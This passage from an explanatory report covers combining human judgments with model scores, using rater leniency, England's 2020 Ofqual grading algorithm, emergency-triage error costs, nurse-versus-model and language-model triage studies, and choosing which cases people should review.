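| Text difficulty | Mean squared error | 8.66 | 29.00 | 8.19 |
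| Dots | Rank correlation | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.943 |
| Dots | Mean squared error | 65.16 | 11.75 | 9.59 |

The text test provides little evidence about real raters, because the researchers simulated the human comparisons from the 490 documents' known reading levels. They also made the model's scores by adding errors to those levels. Even so, the combination wasn't always best. In three of the seven versions of the first stage, the model alone ranked the texts better than the combination did, and in one of those three the human scores alone had a smaller squared error.

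The dots test is more convincing because 300 people made the 8,700 comparisons. In all seven versions, the combination had a squared error 13% to 18% below the model's and a better rank correlation than either source alone. But people had an advantage, since they saw complete images while the software counted dots in damaged copies. An organisation whose raters and model read the same text should expect a smaller gain. Part of the improvement in rank correlation comes from ties, which Kendall's τ penalises less than reversed pairs.

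Estimating each rater's precision made little difference to the dots results. A simpler version that treats all raters alike had an error of 9.73, compared with 9.59 for the best result and 10.24 for two versions that estimate precision. Using people's rankings instead of their numerical estimates did help. Scores that followed the rankings were better for all four kinds of image damage, which supports the idea that people compare more reliably than they score. But neither experiment shows how well the method works with lenient raters, because people had no reason to be generous in either one.

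### Leniency towards particular people

Leniency that favours some people over others changes the order, and the projection carries that change into the scores. Suppose four essays deserve 52, 56, 60 and 70, and the model scores them all correctly. A teacher who likes the weakest pupil ranks that pupil's essay second best. In her order, from worst to best, the model's scores are 56, 60, 52 and 70, and the projection turns them into 56, 56, 56 and 70. The favoured pupil gains four points and the pupil who deserved 60 loses four. The projection keeps the average fixed, so any points one pupil gains are lost by others. Halo effects distort the order, and therefore the scores, in the same way.

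*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) reviews studies that looked for this kind of favouritism in teachers. In one of them, Burgess and Greaves (2009) compared teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds with externally marked tests and found that teachers were harder on pupils who received free school meals, pupils with special educational needs and black pupils. Across the studies, the effects are usually small and often inconsistent. The most consistent is a bias against pupils with special educational needs, and there are signs of a slight bias in favour of girls.

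### England's exam grades in 2020

The largest real use of human rankings with a statistical scale began in March 2020, when the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of COVID-19. The cancelled exams included GCSEs and A levels. Pupils take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and A levels largely decide university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to award grades without exams, and explains its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

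Schools sent in more than 5 million grades, each the one a teacher thought the pupil would most likely have achieved. They also ranked the pupils within each grade. Except in small groups, Ofqual then ignored the teachers' grades and used only their order. A statistical model supplied the share of pupils in each school who would get each grade. For each subject and grade, the predicted share of pupils at that grade or better was

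P = c + r(q − p)

where c is the share in the school's recent results, covering three years for A levels. To allow for a stronger or weaker year group, the model also predicted results from pupils' earlier exams, using the national relationship between the two. The prediction is q for this year's pupils and p for the school's past pupils. The share of pupils with earlier results on record is r, taken from this year or the past years, whichever is lower.

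A class has 20 pupils, in a school where 20% of past pupils got an A or better. Earlier results would have predicted 22% for those past pupils, and they predict 27% for this year's class. If every pupil has earlier results on record, the predicted share for the class is 20% + (27% − 22%) = 25%, or five pupils. The table shows an invented example for all the grades.

| Grade | Past pupils at this grade or better | Prediction for this year | Ranks given this grade by the model | Ranks given this grade by the teacher |
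|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1–2 |
| A | 20% | 25% | 2–5 | 3–8 |
| B | 50% | 55% | 6–11 | 9–14 |
| C | 80% | 85% | 12–17 | 15–19 |
| D | 95% | 95% | 18–19 | 20 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 20 | None |

The model lowers ten of the teacher's 20 grades by one grade each. If the teacher had given all 20 pupils an A*, the results would have been the same.

Exam boards then adjusted the results nationally. They gave each pupil a notional mark based on the pupil's position in the class, with each grade spanning 100 marks. They set national grade boundaries so that the country's results matched a prediction. The pupil ranked 11th in this class would be eight marks above the boundary for a B. If the boards had raised that boundary by ten marks, this pupil would have got a C.

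Unlike Aggregate-then-Calibrate, Ofqual's model had no score for any individual pupil, so it could not check a teacher's ranking, and any favouritism in the ranking carried over into the grades. Ofqual considered adjusting for bias against particular groups but decided not to. It couldn't tell which schools' rankings were biased, and an adjustment would have moved pupils up or down because of their sex, ethnicity or background.

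Fixed shares also gave schools a reason to rank some pupils unfairly. Schools had entered private candidates for the exam without teaching them, and some people feared that schools would rank these candidates at the bottom to protect their own pupils. Ofqual therefore left private candidates out of the calculation and fitted them in afterwards according to their rank.

### How optimistic the teachers were

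Earlier research had led Ofqual to expect generous grades. In ordinary years, about a third of teachers' predictions were too high, about half were right and about a sixth were too low. In 2011, for example, 65% of 332,300 pupils taking GCSE English with one exam board got a C or better, but their teachers had predicted that 77% would.

Ofqual expected the rankings to be better than the grades, because recent studies had found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' predictions and actual results. But a correlation across many schools partly reflects differences between schools, so it may overstate how well a teacher can rank one class.

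The table shows A level results in England.

| Grade or better | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| D | 90.8% | 96.4% | 92.3% |
| E | 97.5% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

The teachers' grades were on average 0.52 of a grade higher than the previous year's, calculated by adding up the differences between the first two columns of results. In a normal year the share of pupils at each grade changes far less. Between 2018 and 2019, for instance, the share with an A or better changed by one percentage point.

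Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. These predictions can be reasonable for each pupil but too generous overall. If ten pupils each have a 60% chance of an A, a teacher can reasonably predict an A for all ten, but only about six would get it.

### Small groups and who gained from them

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a few pupils take a subject, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small groups. It measured group size with the harmonic mean of the number of entries this year and the total number in the past data, which is small if either number is. Groups with a mean below 5 received their teachers' grades, those above 15 received the model's, and those in between received a mixture. A class of eight with 24 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teacher's grades made up 30%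 of the mixture.

This left the teachers' optimism in place for small groups and removed it for large ones. Ofqual could have kept the national totals at the usual level by grading large groups more harshly, but it decided this would be unfair to the pupils in them.

The effect was largest in subjects with many small groups. In music, 69% of schools had groups small enough to receive the teachers' grades, and the share of pupils with an A or better rose by 16.5 percentage points from 2019. In mathematics, 9% of schools had such groups, and the share rose by 0.8 points. Among pupils who took both mathematics and further mathematics, a harder subject with smaller classes, 3.1% got a higher grade in further mathematics, compared with 0.2% the year before.

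Independent schools, which tend to have small classes, also gained. Their share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual said that changes differ between types of school in normal years too. Independent schools gained more than comprehensives only at high grades; at grade C or better, they gained 2.3 points and comprehensives 2.5.

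### How accurate the model was

Ofqual tested the model by predicting 2019 grades from earlier results. The model predicted the exact grade for 68% of pupils in A level history, 61% in mathematics, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. Among schools with at least ten entries in a subject, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A level subjects. Ofqual considered this comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking.

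But the test ranked pupils by their real 2019 exam results, because no teachers' rankings existed for that year. This is equivalent to assuming that every teacher would rank a class perfectly. Mistakes in the rankings would have made the results worse by an unknown amount.

The test also doesn't show that the calculated grades were more accurate for individual pupils than the teachers' own. In earlier research, teachers' predictions were exactly right about half the time. The model was right about 50% to 68% of the time in most of the large subjects, but it was given perfect rankings. With real rankings, its advantage could have been small or non-existent. Its advantage was clearer in getting the overall distribution right and treating large groups in different schools alike.

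Ofqual says it chose the most accurate model that didn't systematically affect particular groups of pupils. In all eight subjects for which it published a comparison, at least one other model was more accurate, though never by much more than two percentage points. Ofqual also considered how easy a model was to run and explain.

### The withdrawal and what came after

The calculated A level grades were lower than the teachers' grades in 39.1% of cases (about 281,000), the same in 58.7% and higher in 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more.

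Later in August 2020, the government and Ofqual abandoned the method, and each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Stratton and colleagues wrote for Ofqual a year later that the method "did not command public confidence".

They found that the teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than exam results from 2018 and 2019 at both GCSE and A level. The increase was fairly even across kinds of pupil. At A level, all the characteristics of pupils and schools they examined, apart from earlier results, explained less than 1% of the variation in grades. Girls and pupils at independent schools gained slightly more than others at A level, and small groups got slightly higher grades than large ones. The difference between small and large groups suggests Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where they were a little more generous than usual.

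Leniency varied more between subjects. Grades rose most in subjects with a lot of coursework, perhaps because teachers relied on coursework marks, which are usually a pupil's best. An analysis by He and Black (2020), which Stratton and colleagues cite, found that the order of subjects by difficulty changed much more than it usually does from one year to the next.

This evidence fits the idea that most of the leniency was a general upward shift, which a ranking would remove. We can't tell from it whether teachers ranked their pupils correctly, because nobody sat the exams. A teacher who swapped two similar pupils in the order would have left every average in the study unchanged.

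### Objections to the method

The best-known objection concerned strong pupils in schools with weak past results. Suppose nobody at a school has recently got an A* in a subject. In Ofqual's example figures, a pupil whose earlier results are in the top tenth nationally has a 36% chance of an A*, while a pupil in the fifth tenth has a 0.5% chance. If one pupil in a class of 20 is in the top tenth and the other 19, like the school's past pupils, are in the fifth, the predicted share of A*s rises from zero to 1.8%. That is about a third of a pupil, so nobody gets an A*, however certain the teacher is that the strong pupil deserves one.

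Ofqual answered that the model did allow for stronger year groups, and that past trends were too unreliable to justify a larger allowance. Only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. This is a good argument against assuming that a school's results will keep improving, but it doesn't address the case of an exceptional pupil in a school with stable results. Ofqual's test also showed that schools' actual results changed more from year to year than the model predicted, so the model would have missed some real improvements.

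Pupils also objected that their grades depended on other people's results from earlier years. Ofqual replied that the teacher's ranking reflected each pupil's own work, and that pupils who disagreed with their grade could take an exam in the autumn. But a ranking only compares a pupil with classmates, so it can't show that the whole class is better than earlier ones, or that the best pupil is far ahead of the second best.

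Overruling teachers in this way raised a question of legitimacy. Ofqual had consulted the public, and its first consultation received more than 12,500 responses. In a later one, 89% of respondents supported its general aims, but only 54% agreed that statistics should count for more than teachers' grades. Ofqual argued that accepting the teachers' grades would be unfair to pupils whose teachers had been strict, and to pupils from other years who would compete with that year's pupils for university places and jobs.

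Some of these failures were statistical. The model couldn't identify exceptional pupils, it removed leniency from large groups but not small ones, and Ofqual had no evidence of how accurate the rankings were. Better data could have reduced all three problems. For example, work marked on a common scale would have given the model a score for each pupil, which Aggregate-then-Calibrate requires.

Better data wouldn't have solved the political problem of how many grades were lowered. The education secretary had asked for a distribution of grades similar to that of previous years, and the teachers' grades were half a grade too high. Restoring the 2019 distribution by lowering grades by one step each would have affected at least 52% of them, even with perfect knowledge of every pupil. Ofqual lowered fewer because it left some of the leniency in. Pupils who fell short of their teachers' predictions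 in 2020 had only a calculation to explain it, instead of the usual exam result.

No pupil could lose a grade under the rule that replaced the model, but the rule is harder to defend statistically. Taking the higher of two grades gives results that are too generous on average even if neither grade is biased, and here one of them was already half a grade too high.

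## Emergency triage and the cost of each kind of error

In an emergency department, underestimating how urgently a patient needs care is much worse than overestimating it. A patient with a dangerous infection who waits three hours may die, while a patient with a sprained ankle who sees a doctor at once mainly takes up time that someone else could have used. Exam grading is different, because a grade one step too high is about as wrong as one a step too low. To combine a nurse's judgment with a model's, a hospital therefore has to decide how bad each kind of triage mistake is.

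Most American emergency departments triage patients with the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Level 1 is for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 5 is for those who need little more than an examination. Under-triage, the lenient error, means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. A nurse's false-acceptance rate here is the share of emergencies that she lets wait.

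### The threshold for treating a patient as urgent

Suppose a patient has a probability p of being an emergency. If the nurse rates the patient as urgent, the expected cost is (1 − p)Cₒ, where Cₒ is the cost of over-triage. If she lets the patient wait, it is pCᵤ, where Cᵤ is the cost of under-triage. Rating the patient as urgent is better when p is above

Cₒ / (Cₒ + Cᵤ)

If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent rating, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. The average radiologist in Chan and colleagues' study seemed to regard a missed pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as a false positive, and the same ratio here would put the threshold at 13%.

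Over-triage does little harm on a quiet night, but in a crowded department an unnecessary urgent rating may delay care for a real emergency. If crowding doubles the harm from over-triage, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%, so a nurse who lets more patients wait on busy nights may be acting sensibly. A five-level index needs four thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring levels.

### Mistaken beliefs and deliberate caution

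A nurse's rating depends on both her estimate of the risk and her threshold for acting on it. Suppose two nurses each rate 1,000 patients as urgent, and both use a threshold of 5%. The first nurse's patients each have an 8% risk of an emergency, and she knows it. The second nurse's patients each have a 2% risk, but she believes it is 8%. Afterwards, 92% of the first nurse's patients and 98% of the second's turn out not to have had an emergency, so both nurses seem far too cautious.

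Only the second nurse is making a mistake. If her patients had waited, the hospital would have avoided 980 unnecessary urgent ratings and missed 20 emergencies. Each missed emergency is as bad as 19 unnecessary ratings, so the 20 are as bad as 380, which leaves a net benefit equal to avoiding 600 unnecessary ratings. If the first nurse's patients had waited, the hospital would have avoided 920 unnecessary ratings but missed 80 emergencies. Those are as bad as 1,520 unnecessary ratings, which leaves a net harm equal to 600 unnecessary ratings.

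Hospitals can distinguish the two causes by asking nurses for the probability of an emergency before they choose a triage level, then comparing those probabilities with what happened. Under-triage can also have either cause. A nurse who lets a patient with a 10% risk wait may believe the risk is 3%, or she may think that missing an emergency is only four times as bad as an unnecessary urgent rating. Better information about risk would help in the first case, but in the second the hospital has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

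A nurse's deliberate caution causes no difficulty when an analyst combines her verdict with a model's probability. Her measured error rates already reflect her threshold, so an "urgent" from a very cautious nurse raises the estimated risk only slightly. The hospital then applies its own threshold to the combined probability, so caution enters the decision only once.

When doctors treat internal bleeding, their caution can look like error. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians admitted 86% of them, but only about 42% of all the patients had an adverse outcome. Patients were counted as having an adverse outcome if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

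The researchers compared the physicians with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The table restates their results per 1,000 patients and adds a weighted total of errors, counting each unnecessary admission as 1 and each missed patient as 19.

| Who is admitted | Correct decisions | Missed patients | Unnecessary admissions | Cost |
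|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 55% | 4 | 441 | 521 |
| Score above 1 | 60% | 8 | 389 | 548 |
| Score above 2 | 66% | 13 | 331 | 570 |
| Score above 7 | 79% | 113 | 93 | 2,247 |

The most accurate rule has by far the highest cost. It beats the physicians only if missing a patient is less than about 3.2 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The other three have costs too close to rank, because a change of half a percentage point in the share of adverse outcomes caught changes the cost by about 40.

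The physicians' caution is probably deliberate. According to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), American and international guidelines expect decision rules for these patients to catch at least 99% of those at risk, and the physicians met that standard. Their decisions alone don't prove that the caution was deliberate, however, because physicians who overestimated everyone's risk would also admit nearly everyone.

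### Why each hospital has to measure its own errors

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. It compared each patient's triage level with the treatment they later received. Nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They over-triaged in 28.9% of visits and under-triaged in 3.3%, so over-triage was about nine times as common.

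The rate of under-triage is low partly because few patients are critically ill. Among those who needed critical treatment, nurses put only 65.9% in the top two levels, so they missed about a third. An organisation that looks only at the overall rate of under-triage could easily overlook this.

These figures are also based on hindsight. A patient with a 10% risk belongs near the front of the queue if the threshold is 5%. But a level 2 rating counts as over-triage if the patient turns out to need fewer than two kinds of test or treatment. Some of the 28.9% were therefore good decisions, and some of the under-triaged patients may have deteriorated in ways nobody could have foreseen.

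A study of children in Istanbul found errors mostly in the other direction. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, compared nurses' ratings of 1,505 children with those of paediatricians who saw the same children within half an hour of arrival. The paediatricians put 129 children in level 2 and none in level 1. Nurses recognised 48 of these 129 critical children and raised one false alarm among the other 1,376.

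Two tables in this study give different counts for the rest of the nurses' errors. One lists 187 children as over-triaged and 519 as under-triaged. The other shows how many children received each combination of ratings, and its cells add up to 295 over-triaged and 411 under-triaged. Both give 706 errors in total. The second table is probably right, because its columns match the number of children that the paediatricians put in each level. The count of 48 out of 129 doesn't depend on which table is right.

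The detailed table also shows that the nurses mainly erred by choosing level 4 too often. They gave it to 878 children, whereas the paediatricians gave it to 353. The nurses thus rated 304 children as less urgent than they were and 276 as more urgent. Graders show the same central tendency, and no uniform adjustment can remove it. If the hospital moved every rating up one level, the number of correct ratings would fall from 799 to 387.

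The table compares the two studies. Its last two rows show how a nurse's verdict would change a risk of 10%, if her mistakes are independent of the model's.

| | California | Istanbul |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Treatment the patient received | Paediatrician's rating |
| Over-triaged | 28.9% | 12% or 20% |
| Under-triaged | 3.3% | 34% or 27% |
| Critical patients recognised | 66% | 37% |
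| False alarms among other patients | 17% | 0.07% |
| Risk after "not critical" | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Risk after "critical" | 31% | 98% |

With a 5% threshold, a "not critical" judgment from a Californian nurse would be just enough to let this patient wait, but the same judgment from a nurse in Istanbul would not. A hospital that used the other study's error rates would make the wrong decision.

The nurses in Istanbul told critical patients from others at least as well as the nurses in California. Their d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, is about 2.9, compared with 1.4 in California. Part of this gap comes from the reference standard, since agreeing with a doctor who sees the same child is easier than predicting treatment. The Istanbul nurses' main problem seems to be a threshold so strict that they called a child critical only when they were almost certain. The data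 don't show whether they underestimated the risk or were protecting scarce places.

Differences between nearby hospitals, and even between colleagues, can also be large. The hospitals in Sax and colleagues' study belonged to one health system and used the same index, yet their under-triage rates varied threefold. In *Reliability and validity of Chengdu pediatric emergency triage criteria*, two nurses rated the same 20,540 past cases from one Chinese hospital. They agreed with the experts on 88% and 92% of cases overall, but on only 16% and 68% at level 1.

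A nurse's errors may also depend on the patient. After adjusting for other differences, Sax and colleagues found that under-triage was 18.5% more likely for Black patients than for white patients. It was also 30% more likely for patients taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. A model given the medication list could help with patients on these drugs, but only if the analyst measures the nurses' error rates for them separately.

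### A child with a 10% risk

Suppose a calibrated model gives a child in Istanbul a 10% risk of being critical, and the nurse says "not critical". Nurses there said this about 81 of 129 critical children (62.8%) and 1,375 of 1,376 others (99.9%). By the likelihood-ratio rule, the nurse's verdict multiplies the child's 1-to-9 odds of being critical by 0.628 / 0.999, which lowers the risk to about 6.5%. That is still above the 5% threshold, so the child should be treated as urgent.

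Of 1,000 such children, 100 would be critical, and nurses would miss about 63 of them. Letting everyone they called "not critical" wait would cost 63 × 19, or about 1,190, while treating all of those children as urgent would cost about 900.

If the nurse says "critical", the odds rise about 512-fold and the risk becomes 98%. This figure depends on a single false alarm, but even if the false-alarm rate were really 0.4%, the top of its 95% interval, the risk would be 91%. The risk after "not critical" is also fairly robust, ranging from 5.7% to 7.3% if nurses recognise anywhere from 29% to 46% of critical children.

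Her "not critical" should therefore change the decision only for children whose risk the model estimates at between 5% and 7.7%. Her "critical" should nearly always determine the decision. If she and the model rely on the same signs, either judgment from her will usually be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

Without a model, a hospital with this threshold would have to treat every child as urgent, since 5.6% of the children whom nurses called "not critical" (81 of 1,456) were critical. The model helps by finding children whose risk is well below average and who can safely wait.

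Nurses recognised critical illness more often in children who also had a chronic illness (22 of 37) than in those who didn't (26 of 92). If false alarms were equally rare in both groups, a nurse's judgment of "not critical" would lower a 10% risk to 4.3% for a chronically ill child and to 7.4% for another child. However, the 4.3% estimate is based on only 37 children, and the true figure could be as high as 5.9%.

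Aygun and colleagues also gave ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 each child's age, sex, symptoms, chronic illnesses and vital signs. These language models chose a triage level without stating a probability. The cost in the table again counts a missed critical child as 19 and a false alarm as 1.

| Rater | Correct level | Critical children recognised | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 53% | 48 of 129 | 1 | 1,540 |
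| ChatGPT 4o | 76% | 107 of 129 | 27 | 445 |
| Grok 3 | 47% | 126 of 129 | 213 | 270 |

Grok 3 chose the correct triage level least often, but its errors had the lowest overall penalty. The researchers preferred ChatGPT 4o for its balance, but it is the better choice only if missing a critical child is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Adding the nurses' judgments could still have improved on either model alone. If the hospital had treated a child as critical whenever the nurse or ChatGPT 4o rated the child critical, it would have had at most one more false alarm than with ChatGPT 4o alone. It would also have caught about eight more critical children if the nurses' mistakes were independent of ChatGPT 4o's. The published figures don't show how many critical children the nurses recognised and ChatGPT 4o missed.

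### Do doctors know more than the score?

A clinician can be less accurate than a model and still know something the model doesn't account for. For example, a doctor can ask a bleeding patient about blood-thinning drugs, which the Glasgow-Blatchford score leaves out. Alur and colleagues devised a test for this kind of knowledge.

Patients were paired if they had identical values for all nine of the score's inputs, so no model using only those inputs could tell them apart. The informative pairs are those in which the physician admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. If physicians knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, they should have admitted the one who had the adverse outcome in about half of these pairs.

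Of 1,000 pairs, 44 were informative. In 42 of these, the physicians had admitted the right patient, so swapping the two decisions would have made the result worse. Swapping would have improved the result in the other 2. Such a split would almost never occur by chance.

An important weakness of the test is that admission can affect the outcome. A patient in hospital may receive treatment for bleeding that would have stopped by itself at home. That patient would count as an adverse outcome, while an identical patient who went home and recovered would not. The researchers acknowledge that their test ignores such effects, but they reduced the problem by counting deaths and readmissions among patients who went home. They also point out that a different specialist usually decides on the treatment. Admission itself is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

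The physicians' extra knowledge didn't improve the average prediction much. Alur and colleagues (2024) divided the same patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could find no further differences in risk. For 724 patients they had set aside, predicting outcomes from each group's average risk gave a mean squared error of 0.144. Adding the physicians' decisions lowered it to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

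The physicians' caution helps explain this. They admitted so many patients that learning a patient was admitted multiplies the odds of an adverse outcome by only about 1.3. Learning that a patient was sent home divides the odds by about 24, but physicians sent home only 14% of patients. With a lenient rater, by contrast, rejections are the rare and informative judgments. Asking physicians for a probability instead of a decision might reveal much more of what they know.

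Alur and colleagues also looked for ways to use physicians selectively. One policy left the decision to them in a single group and applied a fixed rule in the other six. Among patients who didn't need to stay, the share admitted fell from 77.0% to 53.6%, but the share of adverse outcomes caught also fell, from 99.7% to 97.4%. That is an improvement only if missing an adverse outcome is less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The policy was one of 2,187 that the researchers compared on the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

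### When adding nurses to a model didn't help

In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked 574 triage nurses at six hospitals in New York to predict whether each patient would be admitted, and collected predictions for 46,912 visits over two months. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 86.7%. Combining the two gave 86.2%, so the nurses' predictions seem to add nothing to the model's.

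These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because only 19.4% of the patients were admitted and always predicting "no" would have been right 80.6% of the time. The model was still clearly better than the nurses. When it predicted admission for every patient with an estimated probability above 30%, it caught 70.8% of admissions, compared with 64.8% for the nurses, and had fewer false alarms.

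The researchers combined the nurse's and the model's predictions with a crude vote. They converted the model's probability to a yes or no at a 50% threshold and predicted admission if more than half of the votes were yes. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, as the description suggests, both votes had to be yes. The nurse could then overrule the model when it predicted admission, but could not add an admission that it had missed.

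Under the likelihood-ratio rule, by contrast, a nurse's "yes" multiplies the odds of admission by about 4.5 and her "no" by about 0.41. If her mistakes were independent of the model's, a "yes" would change the prediction to admission for any patient whose chance of admission the model put between 18% and 50%, and a "no" would change it to non-admission for any patient between 50% and 71%.

The nurse's mistakes were probably not independent of the model's, because the model already used the triage level she had assigned and the notes written at triage. Mount Sinai's announcement of the results, *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, treats the failure of combining nurses' predictions with the model's as a sign of how strong the model was. A fairer conclusion is that this way of voting didn't help. Logistic regression on the nurse's answer and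 the model's probability would have tested whether the nurses added information.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), a smaller study from Hong Kong, raises the same question with a language model. It gave DeepSeek-V3 nurses' triage notes, relevant sections of the local guidelines and similar past cases. It then compared the system's ratings with the nurses' on 226 patients whose later course was known, 130 of whom had needed hospital care or other substantial treatment. The system rated 124 of those 130 as sufficiently urgent, compared with 117 for the nurses and 122 for DeepSeek-V3 without the guidelines and past cases.

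The published test statistic implies that the system caught all 117 high-risk patients whom the nurses caught, plus seven more, so the nurses' ratings added nothing for high-risk patients. The nurses' observations may still have been essential, because the system worked from their notes. Among the 96 low-risk patients, the nurses were right and the system wrong in eight cases, and the reverse was true in seven, so the nurses' ratings may have added something for this group.

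Wong and Wong also weighted each mistake by how bad they considered it: 5 for letting a patient with a life-threatening condition wait, 2 for letting another high-risk patient wait, and 1 for an unnecessary urgent rating. No patient with a life-threatening condition was left waiting. The total harm per 100 patients was 13.7 for the full system, 19.5 for the nurses and 20.4 for the plain language model. The difference between the system and the nurses could be due to chance.

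Publishing the weights lets readers check how much the results depend on them. Treating a missed high-risk patient as twice as bad as an unnecessary urgent rating implies a threshold of 33%, which is far less cautious than 5%. If a miss were more than 2.4 times as bad, the plain language model would do better than the nurses. The full system would have the lowest total at any weight above about 0.14. But the results come from past cases at one hospital, and no nurse saw the system's advice.

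### Triage support in daily use

Few studies have tested what happens when nurses use such a system with real patients. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review from 2025, found only six studies, the largest with 22,272 patients. A much larger study by Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* the same year, covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system.

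*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI triage tool and what changed after its introduction. The tool estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is above a set threshold, it recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and makes the final decision.

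The researchers compared the 180 days before the tool's introduction at each site with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjustment for other changes, the tool's estimated effect was 15.6 of the 19 minutes. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits that ended with a decision to admit or discharge.

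The study had no comparison group, so other changes could explain part of these results. The sites introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, so a single coincidental event is a less likely explanation. But the first site's "before" period would have begun in late 2020, when the pandemic may still have been keeping patients away. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain. Two of them receive royalties from the tool, and the parent company of the firm that sells it funded their analysis.

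The same analysis shows how hard it is to put a price on wasted capacity. A tool that makes a full department 5% more efficient would pay for itself at up to $66.02 per visit if most of the hospital's costs are fixed, but only up to $4.69 if every visit costs the same amount. The cost of over-triage is similarly uncertain, so any threshold based on it is uncertain too.

Shorter stays also don't show that triage became more accurate. Nurses rated more patients as less urgent, which would be an improvement if they had been over-triaging, as the nurses in Sax and colleagues' study seemed to do, but harmful if some of the patients moved to lower levels were emergencies. The tool supplied both an estimate of risk and a threshold for acting on it, so the change in levels can't show whether nurses learned something about their patients or adopted the tool's threshold for acceptable risk.

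## Deciding which cases people should judge, and what they should see

A human verdict is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. In the running example, the organisation passes every answer that is more likely right than wrong. The lenient rater's verdict can change that decision, by the likelihood-ratio rule, only when the model gives the answer a 34% to 91% chance of being right. The organisation has no reason to ask her about answers outside this range.

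### The value of a verdict

Below 50%, the organisation would reject the answer anyway, so only a tick can change anything. It rescues correct answers and lets wrong ones through. Above 50%, only a rejection matters. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the average number of mistakes that one verdict prevents is

pH − (1 − p)F, if p is below 50%

(1 − p)(1 − F) − p(1 − H), if p is above 50%

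where p is the model's probability and H and F are the rater's two acceptance rates, as before. If the result is negative, the organisation should ignore the verdict.

| Model's probability | Mistakes prevented by 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0 |
| 35% | 8 |
| 40% | 80 |
| 50% | 225 |
| 60% | 170 |
| 65% | 143 |
| 80% | 60 |
| 90% | 5 |

The best answer for a person to check is one at exactly 50%, but a verdict on an answer at 65% is worth about 19 times as much as a verdict on one at 35%. The common rule of sending people the cases nearest 50% treats those two answers alike. For a lenient rater, even an answer at 89% is a slightly better use of time than one at 35%.

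Suppose the model's probabilities for 10,000 answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the organisation can afford 4,000 verdicts. The rater prevents 500 mistakes if she decides all the answers between 30% and 70%, and about 580 if she decides those between 39% and 79%. For a severe rater, the best range would lie mostly below 50%.

The range also depends on the burden of asking a person and the harm from each kind of mistake. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, describe systems that ask a person only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. If that burden is a tenth of the harm from a mistake, the range in the running example narrows to between 41% and 73%. If passing a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the cut-off for passing rises to 80% and the range moves to between 68% and 98% (ignoring the burden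 of asking), so an answer at 50% is not worth checking.

These calculations consider one verdict at a time, which can undervalue checking. One tick isn't enough to accept an answer at 30%, but two independent ticks would raise it to 61%. Asking a second rater whenever the first one ticks would prevent 96 mistakes per 1,000 such answers. That takes about 1,635 verdicts, so each verdict prevents about as many mistakes, on average, as a single verdict on an answer at 80%.

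### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers call a related approach learning to defer. A router sends each case either to the model or to a person, who then decides alone. Under the standard rule, which Nalisnick and colleagues analyse, the router should choose the person whenever she is more likely to be right than the model. For yes/no verdicts that means

pH + (1 − p)(1 − F) > max(p, 1 − p)

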